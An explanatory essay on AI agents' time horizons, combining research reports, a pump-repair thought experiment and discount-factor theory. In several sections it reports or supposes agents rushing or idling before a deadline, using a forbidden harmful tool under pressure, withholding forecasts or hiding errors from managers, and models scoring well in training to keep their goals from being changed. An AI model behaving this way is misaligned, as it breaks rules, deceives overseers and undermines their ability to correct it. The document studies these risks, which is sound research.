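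The clearest reports of rushing concern the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes its behavior inside Devin, the company's coding agent. When the model seemed to estimate that it was near the end of its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even when plenty of space remained. After Cognition's engineers gave it a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, it worked normally again. This suggests that the model's estimate of the remaining space caused the rushing, but the report gives no counts and doesn't describe a controlled experiment.

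Anthropic saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrap up early in the same way, but found that the behavior had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5. The tendency therefore seems to vary by model.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful choices more directly. It gave agents a task with a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one, then sent them increasingly urgent messages. Deadlines were one of six kinds of pressure; others included financial losses and threats to replace the agent. By the highest level of pressure, the models had used the harmful tool in an average of 46.9 per cent of scenarios.

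That figure covers all six kinds of pressure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of time. As the pressure rose, the deadline messages also described worse consequences for delay and came from more senior people. Most importantly, the safe tool always failed by design, so an agent could finish the task only by using the harmful one. The experiment shows that many models will break a rule to complete a task under pressure, but it doesn't show that they become careless whenever time is short.

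To exploit a limit, an agent also has to keep track of it, and many do this poorly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a modest correlation, about 0.35, between agents' capability and how well they predicted their remaining budget. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for set periods ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, while Fable 5.1 did so in only 4 per cent. When asked to work for the longest period set for each task, Fable usually stopped early.

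Training can make models more sensitive to a limit. *Engagement Process* (2026) rewarded a model only for solving a mathematics problem correctly within a stated number of tokens. With a limit of 1,000, the model did so 73 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The paper measured accuracy and length, so it is unclear whether the shorter solutions involved less checking.

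An agent that keeps track of time may still not use it for useful work. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. They also cite a 2026 investigation by Von Arx and colleagues into agents believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. Those agents used an external "heartbeat" signal to learn when their runs would end.

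## If an agent can foresee later harm, will it avoid it?

One reply to the argument about the greased bearing is that an agent can predict consequences beyond the period its objective covers. An agent that receives no reward after midnight may still know what will happen to the pump in a month. But that knowledge protects the pump only if it affects the agent's reward today or what the agent wants today.

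### Four pump agents

Suppose again that greasing the old bearing earns 10 today and causes a loss of 1,000 a month later, while fitting a new bearing earns 8 and causes no loss. A short or long objective can go with a short or long forecast, which makes four possible agents:

| | Can forecast a few days | Can forecast a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective ends at midnight** | Greases the bearing and can't warn anyone | Greases the bearing even though it can predict the failure |
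| **Objective covers the year** | Greases the bearing by mistake | Fits the new bearing |

Three of the four agents grease the bearing, but they need different remedies. The agent with the long objective and the short forecast needs information, and it has a reason to look for it. Suppose it thinks a greased bearing has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrecking the motor. It estimates that greasing is worth 9 points, so it greases. But it would give up almost one point to have the bearing inspected first, because a bad result would let it avoid the loss. An agent whose objective ends at midnight would give up nothing for the inspection, and it would grease the bearing even after a bad result.

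An agent that has a short-term objective but can forecast further ahead could at least warn people. A manager could ask it how long the greased bearing will last. But if the manager would stop the pump on hearing the answer, the agent would lose running hours by telling the truth. Its objective also has to give it a reason to be honest.

### What has to respond to the forecast

A forecast of later harm changes an agent's choice only if the forecast affects the agent's reward within its time horizon, or if the agent has some other motive to act on it.

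A rule can make an agent with a short-term objective avoid later harm that it foresees. Suppose a factory's maintenance agent has an objective that only counts results up to midnight. The factory could forbid any repair that the agent expects to fail within 90 days. The agent would apply this rule when choosing a repair, so its objective could still end at midnight, but it would need to forecast 90 days ahead to tell which repairs break the rule. The rule also gives the agent a reason not to forecast, because without a forecast it could make a short-lived repair, such as greasing a worn bearing, and still comply. Someone would therefore have to require the forecast and check it.

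A supervisor's judgement of the plan can also lead a short-sighted AI to work toward long-term results. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year. The person's AI adviser cares only about the reward for its next suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to invent them, the adviser gets the most reward by suggesting steps that actually lead to the billion. Carlsmith assumes that the adviser can't seize control of the reward. If the adviser can fool the person, it will probably suggest a plan that looks good but doesn't work.

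The agent may also have learned an aversion in training. Carlsmith points out that a model could care whether its answer is honest without caring about the answer's consequences. In the same way, a pump agent could dislike greasing worn bearings. This aversion would save the motor next month even though the agent doesn't care about the motor, and the agent wouldn't need to forecast the damage. But the aversion might not cover a different bad repair, such as gluing a cracked seal. An aversion to foreseen damage would also cover the seal, and it would cover more cases as the agent's forecasts improved.

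Without any of these, better foresight can make the damage worse. Suppose an agent makes a repair at noon, and its reward depends only on the repair lasting until midnight. If its estimates of a repair's life can be wrong by a day, it needs a repair with an estimated life of 36 hours. If its estimates are accurate to the hour, 13 hours is enough, so it can choose a cheaper repair that fails at around one in the morning.

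### Do short episodes produce goals that stop at the episode?

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues only what its objective rewards. But a trained agent may have other goals, and some of them may concern what happens after the episode ends.

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect that an agent may not avoid later harm, even if it can foresee it. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that would have increased its reward, called the *gradient*. A consequence that arrives too late to affect the reward can't affect the gradient. He calls the period in which consequences can affect the gradient the *incentivised episode*, and the argument applies whether that period is five minutes or a year. Engineers can penalise a model for ignoring the month after each action by waiting a month before scoring the action, but no training process on Earth can penalise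 a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

Training doesn't push directly towards longer-term goals, and it discourages them whenever they reduce reward. Carlsmith describes a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If it spends that time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it loses reward, and training makes such letters less likely. Engineers can also create these conflicts deliberately, for example by offering a coin-collecting model more coins later if it gives up coins now, and training it to refuse.

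This method works less well on a model that understands it is in training. Such a model could turn down the offer because its goal is to get more coins later, and accepting would lead the engineers to change that goal.

The same pressure works against long-term goals that people would welcome. If a pump agent cares about next year's motor and fits the new bearing, it earns 8 instead of 10, so training on daily running hours will weaken that concern. If both repairs earned the same, the concern could persist. Training on short-term rewards is therefore most likely to remove concern for later harm when that concern conflicts with today's reward.

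### Harmlessness and the foresight of raters

Developers of chat assistants already try to make them care about what happens after the episode ends. They train assistants to be harmless using short conversations, but as Carlsmith observes, they want an assistant to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade. They also would not accept an assistant that completed a short task in a way that poisoned the drinking water a century later.

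The explosion can't affect the gradient. The rater who reads the conversation can, by giving the bomb instructions a low score today because of what they might lead to. An assistant might learn several things from that score:

- to avoid text that resembles bomb instructions
- to say whatever raters approve of, which can lead to flattery
- to avoid helping to kill people, however far in the future

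All of these can earn the same reward as long as raters notice the harm. When a request leads to harm that raters would overlook, only the last gives the assistant a reason to refuse.

Raters' forecasts are also less precise than observed results. In Carlsmith's example, a developer may be able to tell that a model's work will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will also badly harm other people. If the developer rewards the model based on a present impression instead of waiting three years to see the results, the reward can't reflect that difference, so the developer may instil a different long-term goal from the one intended. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has made a related objection to short training, arguing that a reward based on predicted consequences can teach an agent to plan for those consequences.

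### Other sources of longer concerns

Language models may also learn concern for the long term by imitating people. They first learn by predicting text that people wrote, including text about pensions and machines that have to last. To predict what a careful engineer would write about a worn bearing, a model has to predict her objection to greasing it instead of replacing it, even though the training scores each word separately. A model that later acts in the character of such an engineer may therefore consider long-term consequences. But it can also imitate people who cut corners, because its training text includes their writing.

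Another possibility is that goals without a time limit are easier to learn. The goal "solve the problem I've been given" doesn't include the five-minute limit, and Carlsmith thinks that making a model indifferent to everything afterwards would take extra work. A model may also learn a limit in the wrong units. An assistant that has learned to finish tasks within 100 clicks could spread those clicks over weeks. Where a goal does include a time limit, Carlsmith doubts that simplicity favours a shorter one, since "five minutes" isn't obviously simpler than "a month".

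A model might also extend its goals further into the future by reflecting on them. Training may produce a jumble of habits and desires, which the model later tries to make coherent. Some people arrive at very long-term goals this way, through moral philosophy. Carlsmith is wary of relying on the comparison, because many people never reflect like this, and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

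None of these routes guarantees that a model will care about harm. A model that wants gold coins for all time may care no more about the people it takes them from than a model that only wants them today.

### Longer effects from selection among learners

There is experimental evidence for one further route, in which an outer process selects among many learners. Krueger and colleagues had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their past selves. Defecting raised an agent's reward by half a point in the current round and lowered it by a full point in the next. When the researchers used population-based training to select among agents, those with γ = 0 often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

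The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. A model had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict at the next step. Models with ordinary training stayed close to zero. Models trained in large populations with selection often learned to make the bad prediction and benefit from it later.

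Selection over a longer period explains only part of this, because agents sometimes learned to cooperate even when selection happened after every step.

Q-learning sometimes produced cooperation without outer selection, probably because of a misleading correlation. An agent usually repeats its last action, so it usually gets 0 when it cooperates, having cooperated the round before, and −½ when it defects, having defected the round before. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is about as good as defecting, although defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. Its calculation gives the next round no weight, even though the agent appears to be giving up reward now for reward later.

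Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner cooperates, a different learner benefits. In most cases, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though it still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and selection at every step.

In a simulated news service, context swapping didn't work. The researchers trained recommenders to predict which articles users would click, in populations of 20 with selection every ten steps. With selection, the predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This shows that a training process can optimize over a longer period than its designers intended and cause more unwanted change as a result. The simulation can't show how strong the effect is in real services, because the researchers built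 it so that recommendations affect interests.

### The dispute over short-term and long-term systems

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that most powerful AI systems will have short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as with a computer program or a bridge design. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design's strength before anyone builds it. Inspecting the pump at midnight would work the same way.

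Barak and Edelman's essay is mainly about whether AI systems could take control from humans. They argue that this would require long-term systems to be far more useful than short-term ones in several key areas. They doubt it, partly because the distant future is so hard to predict that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Long tasks are also hard to learn by reinforcement. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an agent completes a 100-step task only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so it rarely receives a useful signal. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. They think a long-term goal will reliably emerge from such training only if it is correlated with or causally related to the short-term objective.

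Barak and Edelman's main example is a coding system that earns a reward when its program passes tests. After its release, the system also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it, and then collect easy rewards. They think this worry is unfounded because training rewarded each task separately. Similarly, GPT-3 doesn't fill the page with "blah", even though each further "blah" would be very easy to predict after about ten repetitions.

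If an agent won't sacrifice reward on its current task for reward on the next one, it won't give up reward to sabotage a test. But it also has no reason to care about the people who will maintain its code, so it won't give up reward to make that code clearer.

Critics agreed that AI systems will probably be strongest at short, well-defined tasks, but they described two ways in which long-term goals could still appear. In the first, developers add feedback about later results. Suppose a company rewards a coding system for how well its software runs in the first hour, and the system learns to hide errors. The company finds out a month later and adds these cases to the training data as examples of what not to do. The system may then learn to stop hiding errors, or to hide them for more than a month.

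If a model comes to understand its training, almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to score well, because a high score keeps training from changing the goal. Far fewer short-term goals would lead to such consistently high scores. Training might therefore favour long-term goals, even though it never rewards them directly.

Edelman answered that the first story requires companies to overlook a problem that would hurt their customers and their profits. He considered the second story plausible but speculative, and argued that it would have to happen very consistently to show that only systems with long-term goals can be powerful. The critics replied that even occasional cases would be dangerous if developers couldn't tell which models were affected.

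The two sides were partly answering different questions. Barak and Edelman have a good case that short training doesn't inevitably lead to long-term goals, but the critics only needed to show that it can. Barak and Edelman accept in a footnote that this could happen by accident, and expect preventing it to be easier than aligning a system built to care about the long term. Neither of the critics' stories would help the pump, because in both the model develops a longer horizon to protect itself or its reward.

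### Do language models plan ahead?

Evidence that a language model plans ahead doesn't show that it gives weight to long-term consequences. Language models produce text one token at a time, and at each position the model computes internal values that it can use again at later positions. Ordinary training adjusts these earlier computations partly to reduce errors at later positions, so a model can learn to compute information before it needs it.

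Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared ordinary training with a form of myopic training in which errors change only the computations at their own position. They wanted to distinguish two explanations of why a model's earlier computations are useful later. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something for later use even though it doesn't help now. With *breadcrumbs*, the computations that help now happen to help later too.

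The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. A small model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one. Occasionally, it instead has to give a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already worked out each sine. The ordinary model learned to work out the sines in advance even when the sum came up only 1 per cent of the time, so that each sine had a 90 per cent chance of never being used. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

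Real text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, on 4.6 million short passages:

| Training | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier text | 5.33 |

The myopic model got about 94 per cent of the benefit of using earlier text without learning to prepare for later positions. Most of what helped it with the current token also helped with later ones. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

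The experiments also show that next-token prediction is less short-sighted than it sounds, because the feedback on each computation includes errors later in the passage. This feedback teaches the model to pre-cache, since preparing for its own later predictions reduces its error. This is planning, but the experiments don't show whether the model would accept a worse score to prevent harm to somebody else.

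### Are language models patient?

In an experiment in *Utility Engineering* (2025), language models chose between $1,000 immediately and various sums delayed by 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. People's choices often follow the same kind of curve. The main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to fit a curve.

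In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured language models' patience with a 27-question test designed for people. The test estimates k in the usual hyperbolic formula, where a sum A due in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, so a higher k means less patience. The k was about 0.013 for the human comparison group and a third to an eighth of that for the models. $100 due in 100 days would therefore be worth about $43 today at the human rate and between $70 and $86 at the models' rates.

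This patience wasn't stable. When asked to reason step by step, a model with 4 billion parameters became less patient, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They wrote 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The main model in the study, Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only the smaller Claude models and leading commercial ones such as o3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models used a crude rule that failed for longer deadlines.

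Qwen chose poorly even though it had some information about time. The researchers could tell short-term from long-term options with 99.2 per cent accuracy from the model's internal activity, where time spans from seconds to centuries formed an orderly sequence. Adding a fixed pattern to that activity raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. So a model can represent how far in the future something is without using that information consistently, and its preference for long-term options can change without any new information about the future.

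These tests use hypothetical money and list the later payment as an option. But the pump agent's instructions don't mention the motor. To protect it, the agent would have to think about next month without being prompted, predict the failure, and give up 2 points it could have earned today.

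## When does looking a few steps ahead give the same decisions as looking far ahead?

A short horizon does no damage if a longer one would lead to the same choices. To see when that happens, we can assume that the agent has an exact model of the world and can forecast any distance ahead. (An agent with an estimated model has a separate reason to plan over a short horizon, because longer plans are more exposed to the model's errors.) If an agent with an exact model overlooks a later harm that its forecasts cover, the cause must be a short objective or a shallow search.

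### A discount factor that is large enough

The pump agent fits a new bearing whenever its daily discount factor γ is above about 0.81, so raising γ further doesn't change its decision. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, call this kind of threshold the *Blackwell discount factor*. The same policies (rules that give an action for each state) are best for every γ between the threshold and 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every problem with a finite number of states and actions has such a threshold below 1.

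The proof compares policies two at a time. From any starting state, a policy's discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, so the returns can be equal at only a finite number of values of γ, unless the policies always tie. The number of policies is also finite, so there is a last value of γ at which any two of them swap places, and the ranking stays the same beyond it.

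Below the threshold, the ranking can change many times as the discount factor γ rises. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the range of γ from 0 to 1 as divided into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or get nothing now, 6 at the next step and −8 at the step after that. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. They also show how to build problems in which the best choice alternates between two options any number of times. So if an engineer doubles an agent's horizon and its behaviour doesn't change, a still longer horizon might change it.

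The threshold can also be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a problem about rare events. In a version with rewards instead of costs, an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or take a shortcut, which earns 1. Each shortcut has a 1-in-10 chance of starting a fault. At each of the next two steps, the fault has a 1-in-10 chance of getting worse, and otherwise it clears. If it gets worse both times, the agent loses 1 at every step for ever.

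Each shortcut therefore has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading directly to a permanent loss. The agent avoids the shortcut only if γ is above about 0.999, a horizon of about 1,000 steps. Each extra stage in the fault makes the loss ten times less likely and the required horizon about ten times longer.

Allamigeon and colleagues also calculate a horizon long enough to guarantee the same decisions as looking far ahead. For any problem with four states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and probabilities in whole tenths, it is about 40,000 steps, but it grows exponentially with the number of states. For some methods that learn by trial and error, the experience needed grows roughly with the cube of the horizon, so a horizon ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much experience.

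### How much actions affect what comes next

If an agent plans with a discount factor below the threshold, how much can it lose? Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, answered this for agents with accurate models. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of their results, which uses two quantities:

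- *Action variation*, δ, is how much the choice of action can affect the next state. For two actions in the same state, add up the differences in the probability of reaching each possible next state. δ is the largest such total for any state and any pair of actions, and it ranges from 0 to 2.
- *Value variation*, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states, for an agent that acts optimally under the shorter horizon.

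Let γ be the discount factor the agent plans with, and γ_B the Blackwell discount factor. The agent's loss is the amount by which its return, measured with γ_B, falls short of the best possible. From any starting state,

loss ≤ κ × (γ_B − γ)/(1 − γ_B) × (δ/2)/(1 − γ_B(1 − δ/2))

If δ is 0, the bound is 0, so even an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing. A website that picks a headline for each visitor could be such a case if its choice doesn't affect who visits next or what they want. Lefebvre and Durand use this reasoning to justify treating recommendations as separate choices when one doesn't influence the results of later ones. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, recommendations changed users' interests, so the condition didn't hold.

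Small effects can still matter, because they accumulate. With κ = 1, γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the bound falls much more slowly than the action variation:

| Action variation, δ | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 |

An action variation of 0.2 means that choosing a different action changes the next state at most 10 per cent of the time. Over ten steps of different actions, the chance of ending up in a different state can reach 65 per cent.

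Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by measuring action variation only in states where the short-term and long-term policies choose different actions. If a maintenance robot has several routes to the pump but both policies take the same one, the choice of route adds nothing to the bound. The tighter bound doesn't help with the bearing, because the two policies choose different bearings and that choice completely determines which bearing is in the pump tomorrow. The action variation is therefore 2, its maximum.

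A short horizon loses no reward when an agent's actions don't affect later states, but this offers limited reassurance because such an agent can't cause harm in those states, whatever its objective. The bound also measures only lost reward, so it doesn't capture harm that the reward leaves out. In the earlier example of a solvent that corrodes a pipe, if no reward ever depends on the pipe, a short horizon and a long one lead to the same decision because the damage doesn't affect the reward over either horizon.

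### Shallow search in games

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied how much searching agents need to do in common test environments. Their collection, BRIDGE, has 67 environments based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of video games called Procgen and 33 small grid mazes. None of the 155 environments involves chance, and episodes last from 10 to 200 steps. They mapped every state of each environment, tens of millions in some cases, so they could calculate the best actions exactly.

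They then calculated how well an agent would do, on average, if it took a particular action and acted completely at random for the rest of the episode. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest average turned out to be optimal. These were also the environments in which PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was most likely to find an optimal policy within 5 million steps of training:

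| Is it optimal to choose the action that scores best under random play? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. It has two settings, a search depth k and a number of trial runs m, and it works as follows:

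1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that begin with those actions and continue with random ones until the episode ends. These trial runs are called *rollouts*.
3. Average the total reward for each sequence.
4. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then repeat the process from the next step.

If the agent has A possible actions at each step, there are Aᵏ sequences to try. The *effective horizon* combines the search depth and the number of rollouts into one number:

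H = k + log_A(m)

m is the smallest number of rollouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and k is the depth that makes H smallest. For an episode of T steps, GORP needs T² × Aᴴ steps of play. In the worst case, an algorithm may have to try about half of all Aᵀ possible sequences, so GORP needs far fewer steps when H is much smaller than T. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO solved this 50-step version in fewer than 1.5 million steps, while trying half of all sequences would take about 10²⁵.

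The effective horizon also predicted how much training PPO needed across the collection. The predicted and actual amounts had a rank correlation of 0.81, and half of the predictions were within a factor of 31 of the actual amount.

GORP relies on repeating the same actions to return to the same state, which isn't possible when chance plays a part. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore developed SQIRL, a version that trains a neural network on random rollouts to estimate the value of each action. They added chance to the BRIDGE environments by making the agent repeat its previous action 25 per cent of the time. In more than half of these environments, choosing the action with the best value under random play still achieved at least 95 per cent of the optimal return. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85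 per cent of the environments where PPO and DQN both did, and in none where both failed.

### A shallow search is not a short objective

GORP searches only a few steps ahead, but its rollouts continue to the end of the episode and count every reward. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a problem in which an agent earns 1 for every correct action but receives all the rewards at the end. The effective horizon is still short, because rollouts that begin with a correct action have a higher average score. If the agent's objective left out the final step, every action would earn 0 and the agent would have no reason to choose correctly.

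An older measure, the *effective planning window*, is the number of steps of reward that an agent has to consider to choose well. It was a much worse guide than the newer measure to how much training PPO needs, typically off by a factor of about 100,000. In the delayed-reward problem, this window is the whole episode, so the success of shallow search in BRIDGE does not support objectives that leave out later rewards.

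These results also don't show how often shallow search would miss a serious harm outside games. The researchers chose popular benchmarks to study how difficult learning is, not to test for harms that arrive late and can't be undone.

### A harm that makes shallow search fail

Suppose the pump agent's objective covers the whole month without discounting. Greasing the bearing then earns −990 (10 today, minus 1,000 on day 30), and fitting a new one still earns 8.

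If greasing did no harm, the agent could find the best repair by comparing today's rewards. But greasing causes a loss on day 30, so a planner that simply adds up the rewards within its search depth has to look 31 days ahead, counting today. Any depth from 2 to 30 leads to the same mistake as a depth of 1. Discounting, by contrast, never removes the loss completely, so the pump's Blackwell discount factor is only 0.81, which corresponds to a horizon of about five days by the usual rule of thumb.

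Searching that far can be impractical. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019) note in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* that the computation needed for an exhaustive search grows exponentially with its depth. With two options a day, a 31-day search would have to compare about two billion sequences.

GORP avoids this problem because every rollout reaches day 30. With a search depth of 1, it finds that greasing leads to −990 and chooses the new bearing. If the objective ended at midnight instead, the loss wouldn't count in any rollout, and GORP would grease the bearing at any search depth.

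But random rollouts can also be misleading. Suppose that a new bearing needs careful handling for its first n days. Each day the agent chooses between two loads, only one of which is right, and a single mistake causes the same loss of 1,000 on day 30. A random rollout gets every choice right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the new bearing's average score is 8 − 1,000 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ). The agent can still earn the full 8 by choosing carefully, but with enough days of handling, the average falls below the −990 for greasing:

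| Days of careful handling | Average score of the new bearing under random play | Search depth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | −929.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −988.1 | 1 |
| 9 | −990.05 | 2 |
| 12 | −991.8 | 5 |
| 20 | −992.0 | 13 |

GORP chooses correctly as long as random rollouts cover no more than eight of the days of handling. With 20 days, it therefore has to search the choice of repair and the first 12 days, a depth of 13. The safe repair looks worse than it is because the rollouts simulate an agent that is careless afterwards.

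Even with eight days of handling, when a depth of 1 is enough, the agent needs about 177 random rollouts to have an even chance of seeing one that saves the motor, because only 1 in 256 does. If no rollout saves the motor, the new bearing scores −992 and the agent chooses grease.

Better rollouts would reduce the amount of search needed. GORP can use a trained policy for its rollouts instead of random actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon helped predict how much a pre-trained policy would speed up PPO. In the pump example, a policy that chose the right load 95 per cent of the time would get through all 20 days in 36 per cent of rollouts. The new bearing would then score about −634 on average, and a search depth of 1 would again be enough. A planner could also stop after a few steps and add a terminal value. This works well if the terminal value is close to the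 best return the agent could still achieve. With either method, the score still has to include the loss on day 30.

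## Can a shorter horizon reduce harm from mistaken predictions?

An agent usually has to learn its model of the world from limited data, so some of its predictions are wrong. If it plans far ahead, it may act on consequences that will never happen. Planning over a shorter period can therefore give better results even in the long run, but it also gives less weight to distant harms that are real.

### How small errors grow

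Suppose the pump agent forecasts wear one day at a time, basing each day's forecast on the last. If each step inflates the forecast by 2 per cent, the forecast is 2 per cent too high after one day, 15 per cent after a week and 81 per cent after 30 days. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models, describes errors as compounding in this way.

Prediction errors can grow slowly, or even shrink, as a forecast lengthens. They partly cancel if some are too high and others too low, and they can shrink if the system being predicted settles into a stable state. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several learned models in simple environments. One model's error started fairly low but grew exponentially as the forecast lengthened, while the error of three others grew much less. In a task with a spinning object, the error eventually fell, probably because the object came to rest.

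Planning makes prediction errors more harmful because a planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, which is often a plan whose value has been overestimated. Suppose an agent compares ten equally good plans, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 100. The estimate for the plan it chooses will be about 154 too high on average. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem "planner overfitting", by analogy with a statistical model that fits the random noise in a small sample.

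### Planning for less than the period that counts

Jiang and colleagues represent the evaluation horizon with an *evaluation discount factor*, γₑ, and the planning horizon with a *guidance discount factor*, γ. For example, a designer might judge an agent with γₑ = 0.99 but have it plan with γ = 0.9. The agent's loss is again its shortfall from the best possible return, this time measured with γₑ.

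Lowering γ below γₑ can improve the agent's choices only when its model is estimated rather than exact, because a lower γ limits the policies that model errors can lead the planner to choose. At γ = 0, the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the model predicts about the next state. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, so errors in predicting the next state don't change its choice.

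As the discount factor γ rises, more policies become optimal under at least one possible model, and every policy that already met this condition continues to meet it. Jiang and colleagues prove the second part by altering a model so that its state changes less often. Suppose a policy is optimal in some model at γ = 0.9. If the state instead stays the same with probability 10/11 at each step, and otherwise changes as it did before, an agent with γ = 0.99 ranks all policies in the same order, so the same policy is optimal. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1.

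Arumugam and colleagues estimated that this number grows gradually in random problems, so a designer can restrain the planner a little by lowering γ a little.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the loss, for problems in which rewards are never negative:

loss ≤ R × (γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + R × 2c/(1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward, and c measures how far the model may be from the truth. With n observations of each action in each state,

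c = √(ln(2SAN/p)/(2n))

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, N the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and p the chance that the limit fails to hold.

The first part of the limit is the cost of planning for too short a period, which would exist even with an exact model. With γₑ = 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises this cost from 0 to 90R, when the largest possible return is 100R. The second part is the cost of model error. The same change cuts the number that multiplies c from 20,000R to 200R. If c is 0.01, the costs (in multiples of R) are:

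| Planning γ | Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Cost of planning short | Cost of model error | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 98 | 0.08 | 98.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| 0.96 | 25 steps | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0 | 200 | 200 |

If we ignore small changes in N, the limit is lowest at a horizon of 1/(4c) steps, which is 25 here. Quadrupling the data halves c, which doubles the best horizon, up to the 100 steps the designer cares about.

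The formula gives a weak guarantee. No loss can exceed 100R, so a limit of 200R adds no information, and a limit of 87.5R still allows an agent to do very badly. For a problem with ten states, two actions and 95 per cent confidence, reaching even c = 0.01 would take roughly 50,000 to 70,000 observations of each action in each state. The formula is more useful for showing how the best horizon depends on the data.

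### A thousand random problems

In experiments, shorter planning helped with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, and the average rewards lay between 0 and 1. For each problem, they generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions. The planner built a model from each data set and found the best policy for that model at values of γ from 0 to 0.99. The researchers then measured each policy's real return with γₑ = 0.99.

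As γ rose from 0, the loss typically fell and then increased again. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. This relationship held in almost all the individual problems.

A shallow search can help for a similar reason. In the RockSample benchmark, the planner had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

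The random problems suit short planning because each action can lead to any of five of the ten states, so the effects of a bad choice soon fade. None of these problems is likely to involve permanent damage, such as a wrecked motor.

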